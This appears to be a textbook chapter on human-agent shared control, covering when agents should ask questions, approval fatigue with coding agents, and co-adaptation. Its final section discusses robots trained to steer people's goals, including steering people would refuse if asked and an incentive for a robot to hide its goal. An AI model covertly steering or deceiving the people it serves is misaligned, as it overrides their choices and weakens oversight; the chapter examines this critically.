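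The agent can also inform the human through its movements. Robotics researchers call a movement *legible* if an observer can quickly tell where it is going. A robot reaching for the left of two cups can make its goal clear by swinging out to the left, as the operator could in the assistance game described earlier. A *predictable* movement is the one an observer would expect if they already knew the goal. This is usually the direct path, and its first half may be equally consistent with reaching for either cup.

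Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) compared legible and predictable motion in a controlled study, *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*. People had to coordinate with a robot arm by working out what it was reaching for. They worked together more fluently when the arm's movements were legible than when they were predictable. Movements planned only to reach the object and avoid collisions did worst, lowering both efficiency and people's opinion of the robot.

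In that study, the person and the robot moved separately. When both hold the same tool, the robot's exaggerated swing also moves the person's hand, so legible motion probably has greater drawbacks in shared control.

### When channels agree and when they conflict

Combining channels helps most when their errors are independent. If a push on the joystick makes the left cup 4 times as likely as the right one and an independent glance makes it 3 times as likely, together they make it 12 times as likely, which raises the probability from 50 to 92 per cent. If the person glanced left only to see where the joystick was taking the arm, the glance adds no information, and the probability is 80 per cent, the same as from the push alone.

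Channels can also complement each other by measuring different things. In the brain-computer study, the camera showed exactly where the blocks were but not which one the person wanted, while the EEG gave only a rough idea of the direction.

When channels conflict, the result depends on the reliability the agent assigns to each. For example, the person might say "the right cup", which the recogniser identifies correctly 95 per cent of the time, but then press "left" five times more often than "right".

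| Assumed accuracy of each key press | Odds from the words | Odds from the presses | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19 to 1 for the right cup | 1,024 to 1 for the left cup | Left cup, 98% |
| 55% | 19 to 1 for the right cup | 2.7 to 1 for the left cup | Right cup, 87% |

An agent that overestimates how accurately the operator uses the keys will overrule a clear verbal instruction when the key presses conflict with it. The agent may also be wrong to assume that the words and the key presses both indicate the goal. The person may want the right-hand cup but steer left to get around a bottle, in which case the words reveal the goal and the presses reveal the route. An agent whose model doesn't include the bottle can't infer this, however it weights the words and key presses.

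## When should the agent ask the human?

A person decides when to steer, take over or speak, but the agent decides when to ask, so it needs a rule for when an answer is worth interrupting the person.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the operator wants to go left or right, the agent gives "left" a probability of 0.60, and the operator's answers are correct 80 per cent of the time. If the agent doesn't ask, it goes left and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If it asks, an answer of "left" raises the probability of "left" to 0.86, and an answer of "right" lowers it to 0.27. Either way the agent does best to follow the answer, so it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The agent should ask if this gain of 20 percentage points outweighs the burden of the question. If a success saves the operator ten seconds, for example, asking saves two seconds on average, so a question that takes three seconds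 isn't worth asking.

An agent that starts with a belief of 0.90 in "left" should not ask. An answer of "right" would lower that belief only to 0.69, so the agent would go left anyway. The answer would provide about 0.1 bits of information, but it has no value because it can't change the action. When the two options matter equally, the value of an answer is r − p, or zero if p is larger, where p is the agent's belief in the likelier option and r is the probability that the answer is correct.

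This formula covers a single question. Two independent answers of "right" would lower a belief of 0.90 to 0.36 and change the action, so a pair of answers is worth about 0.03 although the first alone is worth nothing. An agent that evaluates one question at a time would never ask the first. (Asking the same person twice may not help much, because someone who misunderstood the question will probably misunderstand it again.)

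Whether the agent should ask depends on the stakes as well as its confidence. Suppose a car is 90 per cent sure that its driver wants it to overtake. Waiting carries a penalty of 1, while overtaking carries no penalty if the driver wants it and a penalty of 20 otherwise. Without an answer, overtaking has an average penalty of 2, so the car waits. If it asks and overtakes only after a "yes", the average penalty falls from 1 to 0.66, even though the answers are right only 80 per cent of the time.

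### Teachers and experts

Avraham and Mirsky added queries to shared control by letting Iosti and colleagues' recurrent learner consult an oracle. An oracle receives the states of both sides, including the one the agent can't see, and returns one or more actions. They tested two types:

- A *teacher* knows the whole shared system and names the agent's best action over the entire run, even if that action fails right now.
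- An *expert* knows only the operator's part and names the action that maximises the operator's next reward.

A human operator is usually closer to an expert. Drivers can say they are about to turn left, but few could say how much torque the steering motor should apply.

The agent also needs to decide when to consult the oracle, and Avraham and Mirsky compared three rules. The *entropy* rule measures how spread out the network's action probabilities are,

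H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

and estimates how much an answer would reduce H. The agent asks if the reduction exceeds 0.25. If H is in bits and the answer would settle a choice between two actions, the agent asks whenever it is less than about 96 per cent sure. It can't know beforehand what the oracle will answer, so it uses the same network to estimate that as well. A network that is confident in a wrong action therefore won't prompt a question, as Avraham and Mirsky point out.

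Under the *utility* rule, the agent asks unless the network gives its preferred action a probability p above 0.95. If the teacher is always right, asking raises the chance of success by 1 − p, so this threshold in effect treats the burden of a question as equal to a drop of 5 percentage points in the chance of success. The rule considers only the current step and can miss mistakes that do harm later.

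The third rule uses Q-learning to choose between asking and not asking in each state the agent can see. A success earns a reward of 50, a failure loses 0.3, and each success from the fifth in a row onwards earns an extra 50. Since Q-learning passes later rewards back to earlier decisions, the agent can learn that a question helps several steps later. Avraham and Mirsky assume that queries carry a penalty but leave its size open because it depends on the application. The rewards here don't include one, so this agent has no reason to limit its questions.

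### Results in three small systems

The first tests used three pairs of automata under the agreement protocol, in which the agent has to match the operator's action. Two of the pairs, Combination Lock and Cases, appeared earlier. In the third, Strategy, the agent has to fail once on purpose after its first success, or it won't reach a point where it can match the operator again.

The table gives the percentage of failed steps in testing, averaged over five runs. Agents using the three rules could ask in both training and testing.

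| System and oracle | Never ask | Always ask in training | Always ask in training and testing | Entropy | Utility | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination Lock, teacher | 98.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Combination Lock, expert | 98.5 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 86.3 | 86.5 | 87.0 |
| Strategy, teacher | 47.1 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 8.3 |
| Strategy, expert | 48.8 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 51.4 | 49.1 | 56.0 |
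| Cases, teacher | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cases, expert | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Queries helped most in Combination Lock, where the teacher leads the agent through the correct sequence and the agent can then repeat it without help. With the expert's advice instead, the agent did about as well as one that acted at random, because at the critical step the operator would accept either of two actions and the expert doesn't know that one of them leads to the sink.

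The entropy rule looks far worse than the utility rule here, but the difference could be luck. Every run with the entropy rule failed either 0 or 98.5 per cent of the time, so an average of 39.6 means that two of the five runs ended in the sink. If each run with the utility rule had the same two-in-five risk, all five would still escape about 8 per cent of the time. (The paper's text also gives the utility rule's failure rate as 0.39 per cent, while its table has 0.99.)

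In Strategy, an agent that always asked the teacher, which advised it to make a necessary mistake, failed only 1 per cent of the time. Asking only in training didn't help, probably because the network learns from acceptance and rejection, so training discourages it from repeating the mistake. An agent that kept asking the expert failed 99 per cent of the time because the expert always recommends what works immediately, so the agent never made that mistake.

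Avraham and Mirsky write that all three rules performed similarly to the best possible strategy in this system, but in their table the entropy and utility rules failed about half the time. With the teacher, only the Q-learning rule came close to the best strategy, because it learned to ask in the state where the agent has to fail. Its results varied by about 18 points across five runs, which suggests that one run went much worse than the others.

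They also conclude that all the rules learned when not to rely on the oracle, since none came near the 99 per cent failure rate with the expert. But the entropy and utility rules don't estimate the oracle's reliability, so agents using them probably stopped asking because the network had become confident. The Q-learning rule can learn that answers lead to failure, but it did slightly worse than the other two with the expert in Strategy. In Combination Lock, the agents kept asking the expert more than the teacher, although the expert's advice was no better than chance.

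In Cases, the oracle had almost nothing to improve because the agent rarely failed even without asking. However, Avraham and Mirsky describe a success rate above 50 per cent as hard to learn there.

### Asking for help with a lander

In Avraham and Mirsky's version of the lunar lander, where the agent controls only the fuel, the teacher and the expert always agree because nothing is hidden from either side.

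| Rule | Failure rate | Queries per 200 steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 34.3% | 0 | 212 |
| Always ask in training | 21.9% | 200 | 205 |
| Always ask in training and testing | 0% | 200 | 213 |
| Entropy | 27.5% | 18 | 206 |
| Utility | 23.9% | 20 | 208 |
| Q-learning | 28.6% | 190 | 208 |

The entropy and utility rules used about a tenth as many queries as constant asking, and Avraham and Mirsky describe the failure rates as very similar. That is true only if the agent stops asking once training ends. An agent that could always ask never failed, while agents using the three rules failed in 24 to 29 per cent of steps. The results for the rules also varied by 10 to 12 points between runs, which is too much to rank them.

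Total reward was almost the same for every agent that learned, including the one that never asked. Random fuel decisions scored −124, so very bad play does lower the reward. A "failure" here may be any decision that differs from the teacher's, which would explain why random choices between two actions failed half the time and constant asking never did. If so, the agent disagreed with the teacher on a third of its decisions and landed just as well, so correcting those decisions barely improved the reward.

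The figures for the Q-learning rule are odd, because an agent that followed correct advice in 190 of 200 steps could fail in at most 5 per cent of them, not 29 per cent. The query counts probably come from training and the failure rates from a different phase.

Programs answered every question in these experiments, instantly and without errors. At the game's usual 50 frames a second, 200 steps last four seconds, so even the rule that produced the fewest questions would require a human pilot to answer about five a second.

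### Asking good questions

People take longer to answer and are sometimes wrong. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, had 42 people play a version of Battleship in pairs. A Captain shoots at ships hidden on an 8 × 8 board, with at most 40 shots and 15 questions per game. A Spotter sees the whole board but can answer only "yes" or "no". The Spotters answered 92.5 per cent of 931 questions correctly. If answers are that reliable, an agent choosing between two equally important options gains nothing from a single question once it is more than 92.5 per cent sure, but it would sometimes still ask under the utility rule's 95 per cent threshold.

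Grand and colleagues measure a question by how much its answer should reduce uncertainty about the board:

information gain = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

Here p is the probability that the true answer is "yes", ε is the probability of a wrong answer, and H is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. The gain is highest when "yes" and "no" are equally likely, reaching about 0.53 bits for ε = 0.1. It is zero if the Captain already knows the answer.

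Language models also played as Captain. Two of the three often asked questions with no information gain, which people rarely did. Such questions made up 18.5 per cent of Llama-4-Scout's and 14.6 per cent of GPT-4o's. When a program had each model propose several questions and picked the most informative, these shares fell to 0.2 and 1.2 per cent.

Better questions alone hardly improved play. The main score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both accurate shooting and finding all the ships, rose by less than 0.03 for these two models. The models got the information but didn't use it to choose better shots. Play improved more reliably with an added program that tracked which boards were still possible and shot at the tile most likely to contain a ship.

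The last addition was a rule for when to ask. The Captain asks a question if

0.95 × (best chance of a hit after the answer) > (best chance of a hit now)

When the best shot has a 40 per cent chance of hitting and an answer should raise this to 45 per cent, the left side is 0.95 × 45 = 42.75 per cent. This is above 40, so the Captain asks. If the answer should raise it only to 42 per cent, the left side is 0.95 × 42 = 39.9 per cent, so the Captain shoots. As in the earlier comparison, the Captain weighs the benefit of an answer against the drawback of asking, which here is the 5 per cent discount.

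With all three additions, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 and GPT-4o's from 0.45 to 0.78. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, scored 0.72 without help. The rule for asking also spread questions over the game. On their own, the weaker models used nearly all 15 questions, mostly at the start, while people and GPT-5 asked about eight and saved some for later.

All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may need less help. The bigger obstacle for shared control is that these methods depend on generating plausible boards. This is easy in Battleship because the rules limit where ships can go. The equivalent for a human operator would be a model of their possible goals and habits, which the agent lacks.

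### One person, several agents

A question is also a greater burden if the person is busy with other questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that depend on one human. The agents carry out delegated tasks, so this isn't shared control in the strict sense, but they face the same decision about asking. For example, each agent might handle one purchase for a manager who forgot to say how soon the goods have to arrive.

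In each period, an agent can search old records for the missing fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the manager a question and carry on while it waits. The manager is available with probability a in each period and answers at most one question. Every failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the fact. If the records contain it with probability 0.6 and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. If the earlier ones failed, the second succeeds with probability 0.21 and the fifth with 0.04.

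An agent that has asked and has no other work should keep searching while the human is away as long as

q × (η + w/a) > c

where q is the chance that the next search succeeds, η is the cost of the human's time to answer, w is the cost of each period of delay and c is the cost of a search. The average wait for the human is 1/a periods. With η = w = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the fifth search is worth 0.13 and the sixth 0.07, so the agent should stop after five failures.

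Wang and colleagues show that it can be better for an agent to ask the human sooner when it has other work to do. An agent with no other work would waste time waiting for an answer, so it can search the records first. An agent with other work can ask immediately and continue working while it waits. In one of their examples, adding one unit of other work raises the probability that the human has to answer from 50 to 75 per cent. Letting agents withdraw questions they have since answered themselves can also raise this probability, while slightly lowering the total cost. An agent that asks less often is therefore not necessarily making better use of the human's time.

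The order in which the human should answer questions depends on every question waiting. Suppose task A is urgent, but the records have a 75 per cent chance of containing its answer, while task B is less urgent and has a 10 per cent chance. If only these two are waiting, the human should answer A first. If task C is also waiting, and it is the least urgent but only the human can resolve it, the human should start with B, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the human free to answer C. A priority score based on each task alone can't put A first in one case and B first in the other.

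Wang and colleagues calculate how much two tasks would delay each other by sharing the human. In the simplest case, when no search can help and no other work is left, the added penalty is the smaller of the two tasks' delay penalties times the average wait. If the human is available half the time and the delay penalties are 4 and 1 per period, the task with the smaller penalty waits two extra periods on average, which adds a penalty of 2. The agents then choose the actions with the lowest estimated total penalty. Over 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this policy incurred an average penalty 0.07 per cent higher than the optimum, while always asking incurred one 31 per cent higher.

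They also tested it on purchasing tasks with language-model agents and a scripted human. When the human was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the agents asked 3.0 questions per set of four tasks, compared with 4.0 under a policy that ignored competition for the human. Costs were 11 per cent lower on average. There were only ten sets and the results varied widely, although the model predicts a similar saving of 9 per cent. When searching was still expensive but the human was always available, the two policies cost the same.

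Two assumptions limit how far this applies to shared control. The first is that the agents never act on a guess. An agent that helps steer a car usually has to, because the car keeps moving while the driver thinks. The second is that the human's answers are always correct.

### What people do when agents keep asking

Data on coding agents cast doubt on the second assumption. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. They may have been right to do so, since most commands are harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one request, partway through a coding session, showed a clearly dangerous command.

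Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session, but fell to about 5 per cent among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, people who catch 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands would have to answer about 7,400 requests for each one they stopped. At 5 per cent, they would have to answer 20,000. Asking a question may therefore make the answers to later questions worse, and none of the rules above accounts for this.

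Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this test, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The testers also worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful.

Users were much more critical of whole plans than of single commands, and rejected 39 per cent of the plans. A plan contains more to disagree with. But the agent presents plans less often, and rejecting one can change many later actions, so each answer is worth more of the user's attention.

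Experienced users supervise the agent differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of the agent's turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They apparently stop checking every action and instead intervene when something looks wrong. Some of this may be selection, since people who stay for 750 sessions probably differ from those who give up after ten.

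The agent also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason, at 35 per cent of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13 per cent of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11 per cent were to get approval. These categories come from Anthropic's own model, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Users' interruptions offer a partial check on this. Their most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the agent could probably have asked about at least some of these first.

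## What happens when the human adapts to the agent?

Operators in shared control change their habits in response to the agent, as programmers do when they stop checking every action of a coding agent. If the agent is still learning, it then changes its behaviour in response to theirs, a process called co-adaptation.

### Four reasons to steer less

Suppose a bend needs 10 degrees of steering and a driver turns the wheel only 8.

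1. The agent learns from its recordings that the driver falls 2 degrees short, so it adds 2.
2. The driver finds that the car turns more easily and steers less. If they give up half a degree for every degree the agent adds, they now steer 7.
3. The agent's recordings are now out of date. They still show 8 degrees, so the agent still adds 2, and the car turns only 9.
4. The agent retrains on new recordings and adds 3. The driver drops to 6.5, and the recordings are out of date again.

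The pair eventually settles with the driver steering 6 degrees and the agent adding 4, twice as much as the agent first calculated. If the driver steered one degree less for every degree the agent added, the agent would keep adding more until the driver stopped steering.

The agent sees only that the driver steers less, which could happen for several reasons:

| Change in the driver | Why they steer less | What happens if someone switches the agent off and tells them |
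|---|---|---|
| Learning the machine | They know how much the agent adds and allow for it | They steer as before |
| Relying on it | They pay less attention in bends | They may react late at first, then steer as before |
| Resisting it | They want a wider line and push back against the agent | They steer as before |
| Losing skill | They have forgotten how much steering a bend needs | They steer badly even when they concentrate |

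Switching the agent off doesn't show whether a driver has learned how it behaves or is resisting it, but asking the driver probably would. The difference matters because more help suits the first kind of driver and annoys the second.

### Estimating how willing a person is to switch

An agent can cope with an operator who changes if the changes follow a rule. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) uses a rule with one unknown number, α, called the person's adaptability. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick towards one of two bottles, while the robot has a reason to prefer the other, perhaps because the person's choice is too heavy. When the robot appears to be heading for a different goal, the person switches to that goal with probability α and otherwise keeps their own. In this *bounded-memory* model, the person judges the robot's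 goal only from its last k moves.

The person's goal may change at any step, but α and the switching rule stay fixed during the task. The robot therefore faces a POMDP whose hidden state is the current goal and α, both of which it can estimate from the joystick. Suppose it initially considers α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 equally likely. It moves clearly to the right, and the person keeps pushing left. If the person's inputs reveal their goal exactly, the probability that they will never switch (α = 0) rises from 20 to 40 per cent, and then to 53 per cent after a second refusal.

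The robot also needs a reason to give in. When a person and a robot carry a table together, pulling in opposite directions gets them nowhere, so the robot has to take the person's goal into account. But here the joystick only sends signals and the robot's commands move the arm, so a robot rewarded only for reaching the better bottle would ignore the person. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore subtract up to 0.32 from the reward at every step where the robot seems to be pursuing a different goal from the person's. The better bottle is worth 11 and the other 10. Ignoring discounting, three steps of open disagreement reduce the reward by 0.96, slightly less than the 1 point gained from the better bottle, and four reduce it by 1.28, so the robot can benefit from insisting only briefly.

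They tested this with 51 people, each of whom cleared the table three times with one of three robots. Participants said which bottle they wanted the robot to take first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better goal. One robot always went for the better goal, one always helped with the person's goal, and one used the model.

By the last attempt, 9 of the 16 people working with the model-based robot were steering towards the better bottle, although they had originally chosen the other. Only 2 of the 17 people working with the robot that always helped ever changed goals. Participants rated their trust in the model-based robot at 3.9 out of 5, which was significantly higher than for the robot that ignored them and not significantly different from the robot that always helped. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports the same pattern of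 better team performance and similar trust in three settings, including social navigation.

These results show that a robot can change people's goals without an obvious loss of trust. They are weaker evidence that people benefit, because the bottles stood symmetrically on the table and only the robot's reward made one better than the other. The trust comparison is also flawed. The researchers told participants with either adaptive robot that it had a mind of its own and might not follow their inputs. They don't report giving this warning to the group whose robot always ignored them, although that group needed it most. With only 16 or 17 people in each group, the researchers could also easily have missed a moderate difference in trust.

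### Strategies that change between encounters

The bounded-memory model needs a list of goals. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, have the agent learn its own description of what the partner is doing. They assume that the partner follows one hidden strategy z during an encounter and may change it before the next:

z_{i+1} ~ f(· | z_i, τ_i)

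Here τ_i is the agent's record of the states, actions and rewards in encounter i, and f is the rule by which the partner changes strategy. For example, a driver might slow down the first time an automated car brakes ahead, then overtake it the next day if it had braked for no apparent reason.

The agent is not told what z is, so it learns a representation of it with two neural networks. The first compresses the record of the last encounter into eight numbers, and the second uses these numbers to predict the movements and rewards in the next encounter. The prediction errors train both networks, so the eight numbers come to describe what matters about the partner's next strategy. The agent then chooses its actions with these numbers as part of the state.

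Xie and colleagues tested the method, LILI, with two robot arms playing air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the other robot had last blocked. An ordinary reinforcement learner ended up defending one side of the table and blocked 44 per cent of shots, while LILI blocked 91 per cent. LILI also learned to influence the striker. Blocking on the left earned a bonus, and LILI drew 41 per cent of shots there, compared with 33 per cent for an even spread. The striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so at most about half of its shots could have gone left.

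The results with people are much more limited. One expert played 40 shots against each robot, and LILI blocked 29 compared with 18 for the ordinary learner. But this version of LILI was trained to do well in the current encounter, ignoring its influence on later ones. The full version had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, and it failed too often when people's shots were less precise than the robot's.

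*Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021) takes a different approach by training its agent, SILI, to slow changes in the partner's strategy. SILI earns an extra reward when the partner's estimated strategy stays close to the previous one.

Both methods assume that every partner changes strategy by the same rule, but people's rules vary. Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022), in *RILI*, train the agent with several partners who follow different rules. The network takes the last four encounters as input instead of one, so it has enough evidence to distinguish the rules. When a new person arrives, the agent keeps the behaviour it has learned and updates only its model of the partner. It then picks the stored movement with the highest predicted reward.

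In the user study, a robot pushed four coloured blocks different distances across a table, and a person stacked them into a tower. The robot had a target tower but could influence the person's choice only through the spacing of the blocks. Each of 18 people built 35 towers, with the robot using either RILI or SILI. Over the last five, the towers built with RILI were significantly closer to the target than those built with SILI. SILI often put all the blocks at a similar distance, and people then stacked them more or less at random.

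This study only partly tested how people adapt, because the researchers told participants which rule to use, such as building from the top down with the closest block first. They feared that everyone would otherwise build from the bottom up. They also appear to have treated each person's five towers as independent observations in the significance test, which makes the result look more certain than a sample of 18 people justifies.

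Each method turns a changing partner into a state that the agent can estimate, but only by holding something else fixed:

| Method | What the agent estimates | When it can change | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded-memory model | The person's goal and adaptability | The goal at any step, adaptability never | The switching rule |
| LILI | A hidden strategy | Between encounters | The rule for changing strategy |
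| RILI | A hidden strategy, using clues to the rule behind it | Both between encounters | Some similarity to the partners in training |

None of them has a place for slow changes such as the loss of a skill over several years.

### Sharing or trading control of a car

How much people come to rely on automation may depend on whether they share control with it or take turns. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) found only a few driving studies that compared the two directly, although they cite a review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from an automated car.

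They list six pitfalls of automation. People may lose track of the situation or of what the automation is doing, lose skill, have too much or too little to do, change their behaviour in ways that offset the safety benefit, rely on the automation too much, or refuse to use it. One of the three argues that a motorised steering wheel remedies these problems by keeping the driver involved, and another argues that traded control would do more for road safety. They eventually agree that sharing control works better in moderately complex surroundings and trading it works better in simple ones. They base this on expert judgement formed over years of classroom debates rather than on measurements.

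Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, made one of the rare direct comparisons. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at 10 metres a second along a road with ten obstacles. On each run, two obstacles were invisible to the driver and two others to the automation, so each side had to cover for the other. Drivers had about four seconds to react to an obstacle they could see. They made three runs with each of these arrangements:

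- *Autopilot*, in which the driver pressed a button to take over
- *Active safety*, in which the automation took over when it predicted a collision
- *Haptic shared control*, in which both turned the same wheel and the driver could overrule the automation by gripping harder

Haptic shared control gave the best overall performance. Autopilot did worst when the automation missed an obstacle, and active safety did worst when the driver couldn't see one. Under shared control, however, the driver and the automation occasionally hit obstacles that both could detect.

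We can learn more from this experiment about how drivers cope with errors than about how their reliance grows. The drivers knew that the automation would miss one obstacle in five, and each run took about 90 seconds. In a real car, a driver might go months without seeing a failure, which gives reliance time to develop.

### Assistance that leaves something to practise

There is even less experimental evidence on skill loss. De Winter and colleagues point out that proving it would require a long study in which one group used the automation and another agreed not to. The evidence from automation is therefore mostly correlational.

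In a 1958 experiment, participants learned to keep a model plane level, then returned to the task after one or two years without practice. For the first 15 minutes they did worse than at the end of their training. Other studies found that people generally retain this kind of continuous control well and forget step-by-step procedures sooner. A driver might therefore remember how to steer but forget the correct sequence for taking over from the automation.

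Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, tried to design assistance that helps people improve. Their method estimates how much a person could learn in each situation s:

learnability(s) = expected reward with assistance − expected reward without it

The difference between the person's performance with and without assistance is small in easy situations, where the person does well alone, and in very hard ones, where even assistance doesn't help, but large in between. The agent scores several possible routes on both learnability and task performance. It also helps less where there is more to learn. If the agent normally has 80 per cent of the control and learnability is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, its share falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.75), or 20 per cent.

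Sixty people took part, half in a racing simulator and half in a parking simulator. Each group of 30 was split evenly between this method, a fixed blend with 80 per cent computer control, and practice without help. Everyone drove alone before and after practising. The practice was short, with two laps of the track or four parking attempts.

| Measure | Nudging compared with the fixed blend | Nudging compared with practising alone |
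|---|---|---|
| Racing, improvement in lap time | About 5 times as large | Significantly smaller |
| Racing, improvement in smoothness and similarity to an expert | Larger | Significantly larger |
| Racing, collisions during practice | Similarly few | Fewer than half as many |
| Parking, improvement from a familiar starting angle | Larger, but with weak statistical support | Larger, but with weak statistical support |
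| Parking, improvement from an unfamiliar angle | More than 7 times as large | Larger |
| Parking, collisions during practice | More | Significantly fewer |

The method seems a reasonable compromise. People who practised alone learned to drive faster laps, but they crashed much more often while learning, which would be unacceptable in a real car. The factors of 5 and 7 are less impressive than they look because the baseline was a blend that left the driver only a fifth of the control, and a ratio becomes large when the smaller improvement is close to zero.

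Srivastava and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce skill atrophy, but they measured how much people improved in about an hour. They did not test whether skilled drivers would keep their skills after using the system for a year, and they recommend longer studies of retention.

### How much research follows both sides

Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, reviewed research published before January 2024. They classified 84 per cent of the papers as covering two-way adaptation, in which the person and the agent both change. Two-way adaptation was a condition for including a paper, so the figure is weak evidence of how common such research is in the field as a whole.

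A search for terms such as "co-adaptation" and "mutual learning" found 242 different papers, of which about 82, or a third, were kept. The reviewers rejected some for their language or subject, and others because they used the term "co-adaptation" when only the agent adapted. The share that measured change on both sides is probably smaller than the 84 per cent, because that figure is based on how papers describe the adaptation, not what they recorded. Some of the studies had only one, two or seven participants.

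### Who chooses the better strategy?

An agent that can predict how people will adapt can also choose its actions to steer that adaptation. Nikolaidis and colleagues give good reasons for wanting this. A person may guide a robot arm towards a grasp that will drop the object, or put a heavy item on top of a fragile one. If the robot has better information, it assists the person poorly by simply obeying.

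Teams can also get stuck with a bad way of working together. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, address this in the cooking game Overcooked. They first train a varied pool of simulated teams and give each a quality score S between 0 and 1. A second network watches a game in progress and estimates the probability p that it resembles each team in the pool. The quality of the current game is then

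Q = Σ_m p(m) S(m)

During training, the agent earns a bonus whenever Q rises over the next few steps. Suppose the pool contains a weak team with a score of 0.3 and a strong team with a score of 0.9. If the game resembles the weak team with probability 0.8 and the strong team with probability 0.2, Q is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. If the agent's actions bring both probabilities to 0.5, Q rises to 0.60 and the agent earns a bonus proportional to the increase of 0.18.

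Thirty people played in three kitchens, ten of them alone with the agent and twenty in pairs. For each team size, the steering agent scored significantly higher than both comparison agents in one kitchen. Single players scored 251 with it, compared with 217 and 174 with the others, and pairs scored 479, compared with 435 and 423. Participants trusted the agent less than they trusted their human teammates. The scores don't show that the agent changed how people played, because its practice partners were also trained differently from those of the comparison agents.

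Another argument for steering is that some influence is unavoidable. The lane-change guard made drivers careless, though nobody intended it. An agent that ignores its effect on people still has that effect, and may leave them worse off than an agent that takes it into account.

The objection to these methods is that they don't require the person to share the agent's goal. The reward could stand for the driver's safety or for the profits of a petrol station that wants drivers to pass by, and the learning algorithm would be the same. The tower study is a harmless example. Parekh and colleagues never told participants which tower was the robot's goal, though if they had, people could have built it in the first round. Steering people is useful when there is no time to explain or when they can't understand the explanation. But it also works when they would refuse if asked, which is when it is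 hardest to justify.

Even an agent with no outside interest can lead people away from what they want. SILI's extra reward for a stable partner could cause a wheelchair agent to keep its user on the same few routes, because a user with fixed habits is easier to predict.

The disagreement penalty of Nikolaidis and colleagues is one limit on steering, since it makes the robot give in to a person who keeps insisting. However, its strength depends on the reward values the designer chooses. If the better bottle were worth 20 instead of 11, it could be worthwhile for the robot to resist for 31 steps instead of three. The penalty also depends on how clearly the robot's movements show its goal. It is halved if a movement fits both bottles equally well, so the robot has some incentive to hide its goal. In the team's simulations, some users who never gave in still ended up at the robot's bottle because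 they had started by moving straight ahead, and by the time the robot recognised that they were stubborn, it was already close to its own goal.

In haptic shared control, the driver can limit the agent more directly by resisting its push. This protects against a single unwanted movement but not against a gradual change in the driver's habits, in which no individual push feels wrong.

A designer could go further by requiring the agent to state its goal and by letting the person veto it. Trust ratings are a poor substitute, because a person who hasn't noticed the steering may trust the agent completely. A better test would be to tell people afterwards what the agent was steering them toward, switch the steering off, and see whether they keep the new strategy.
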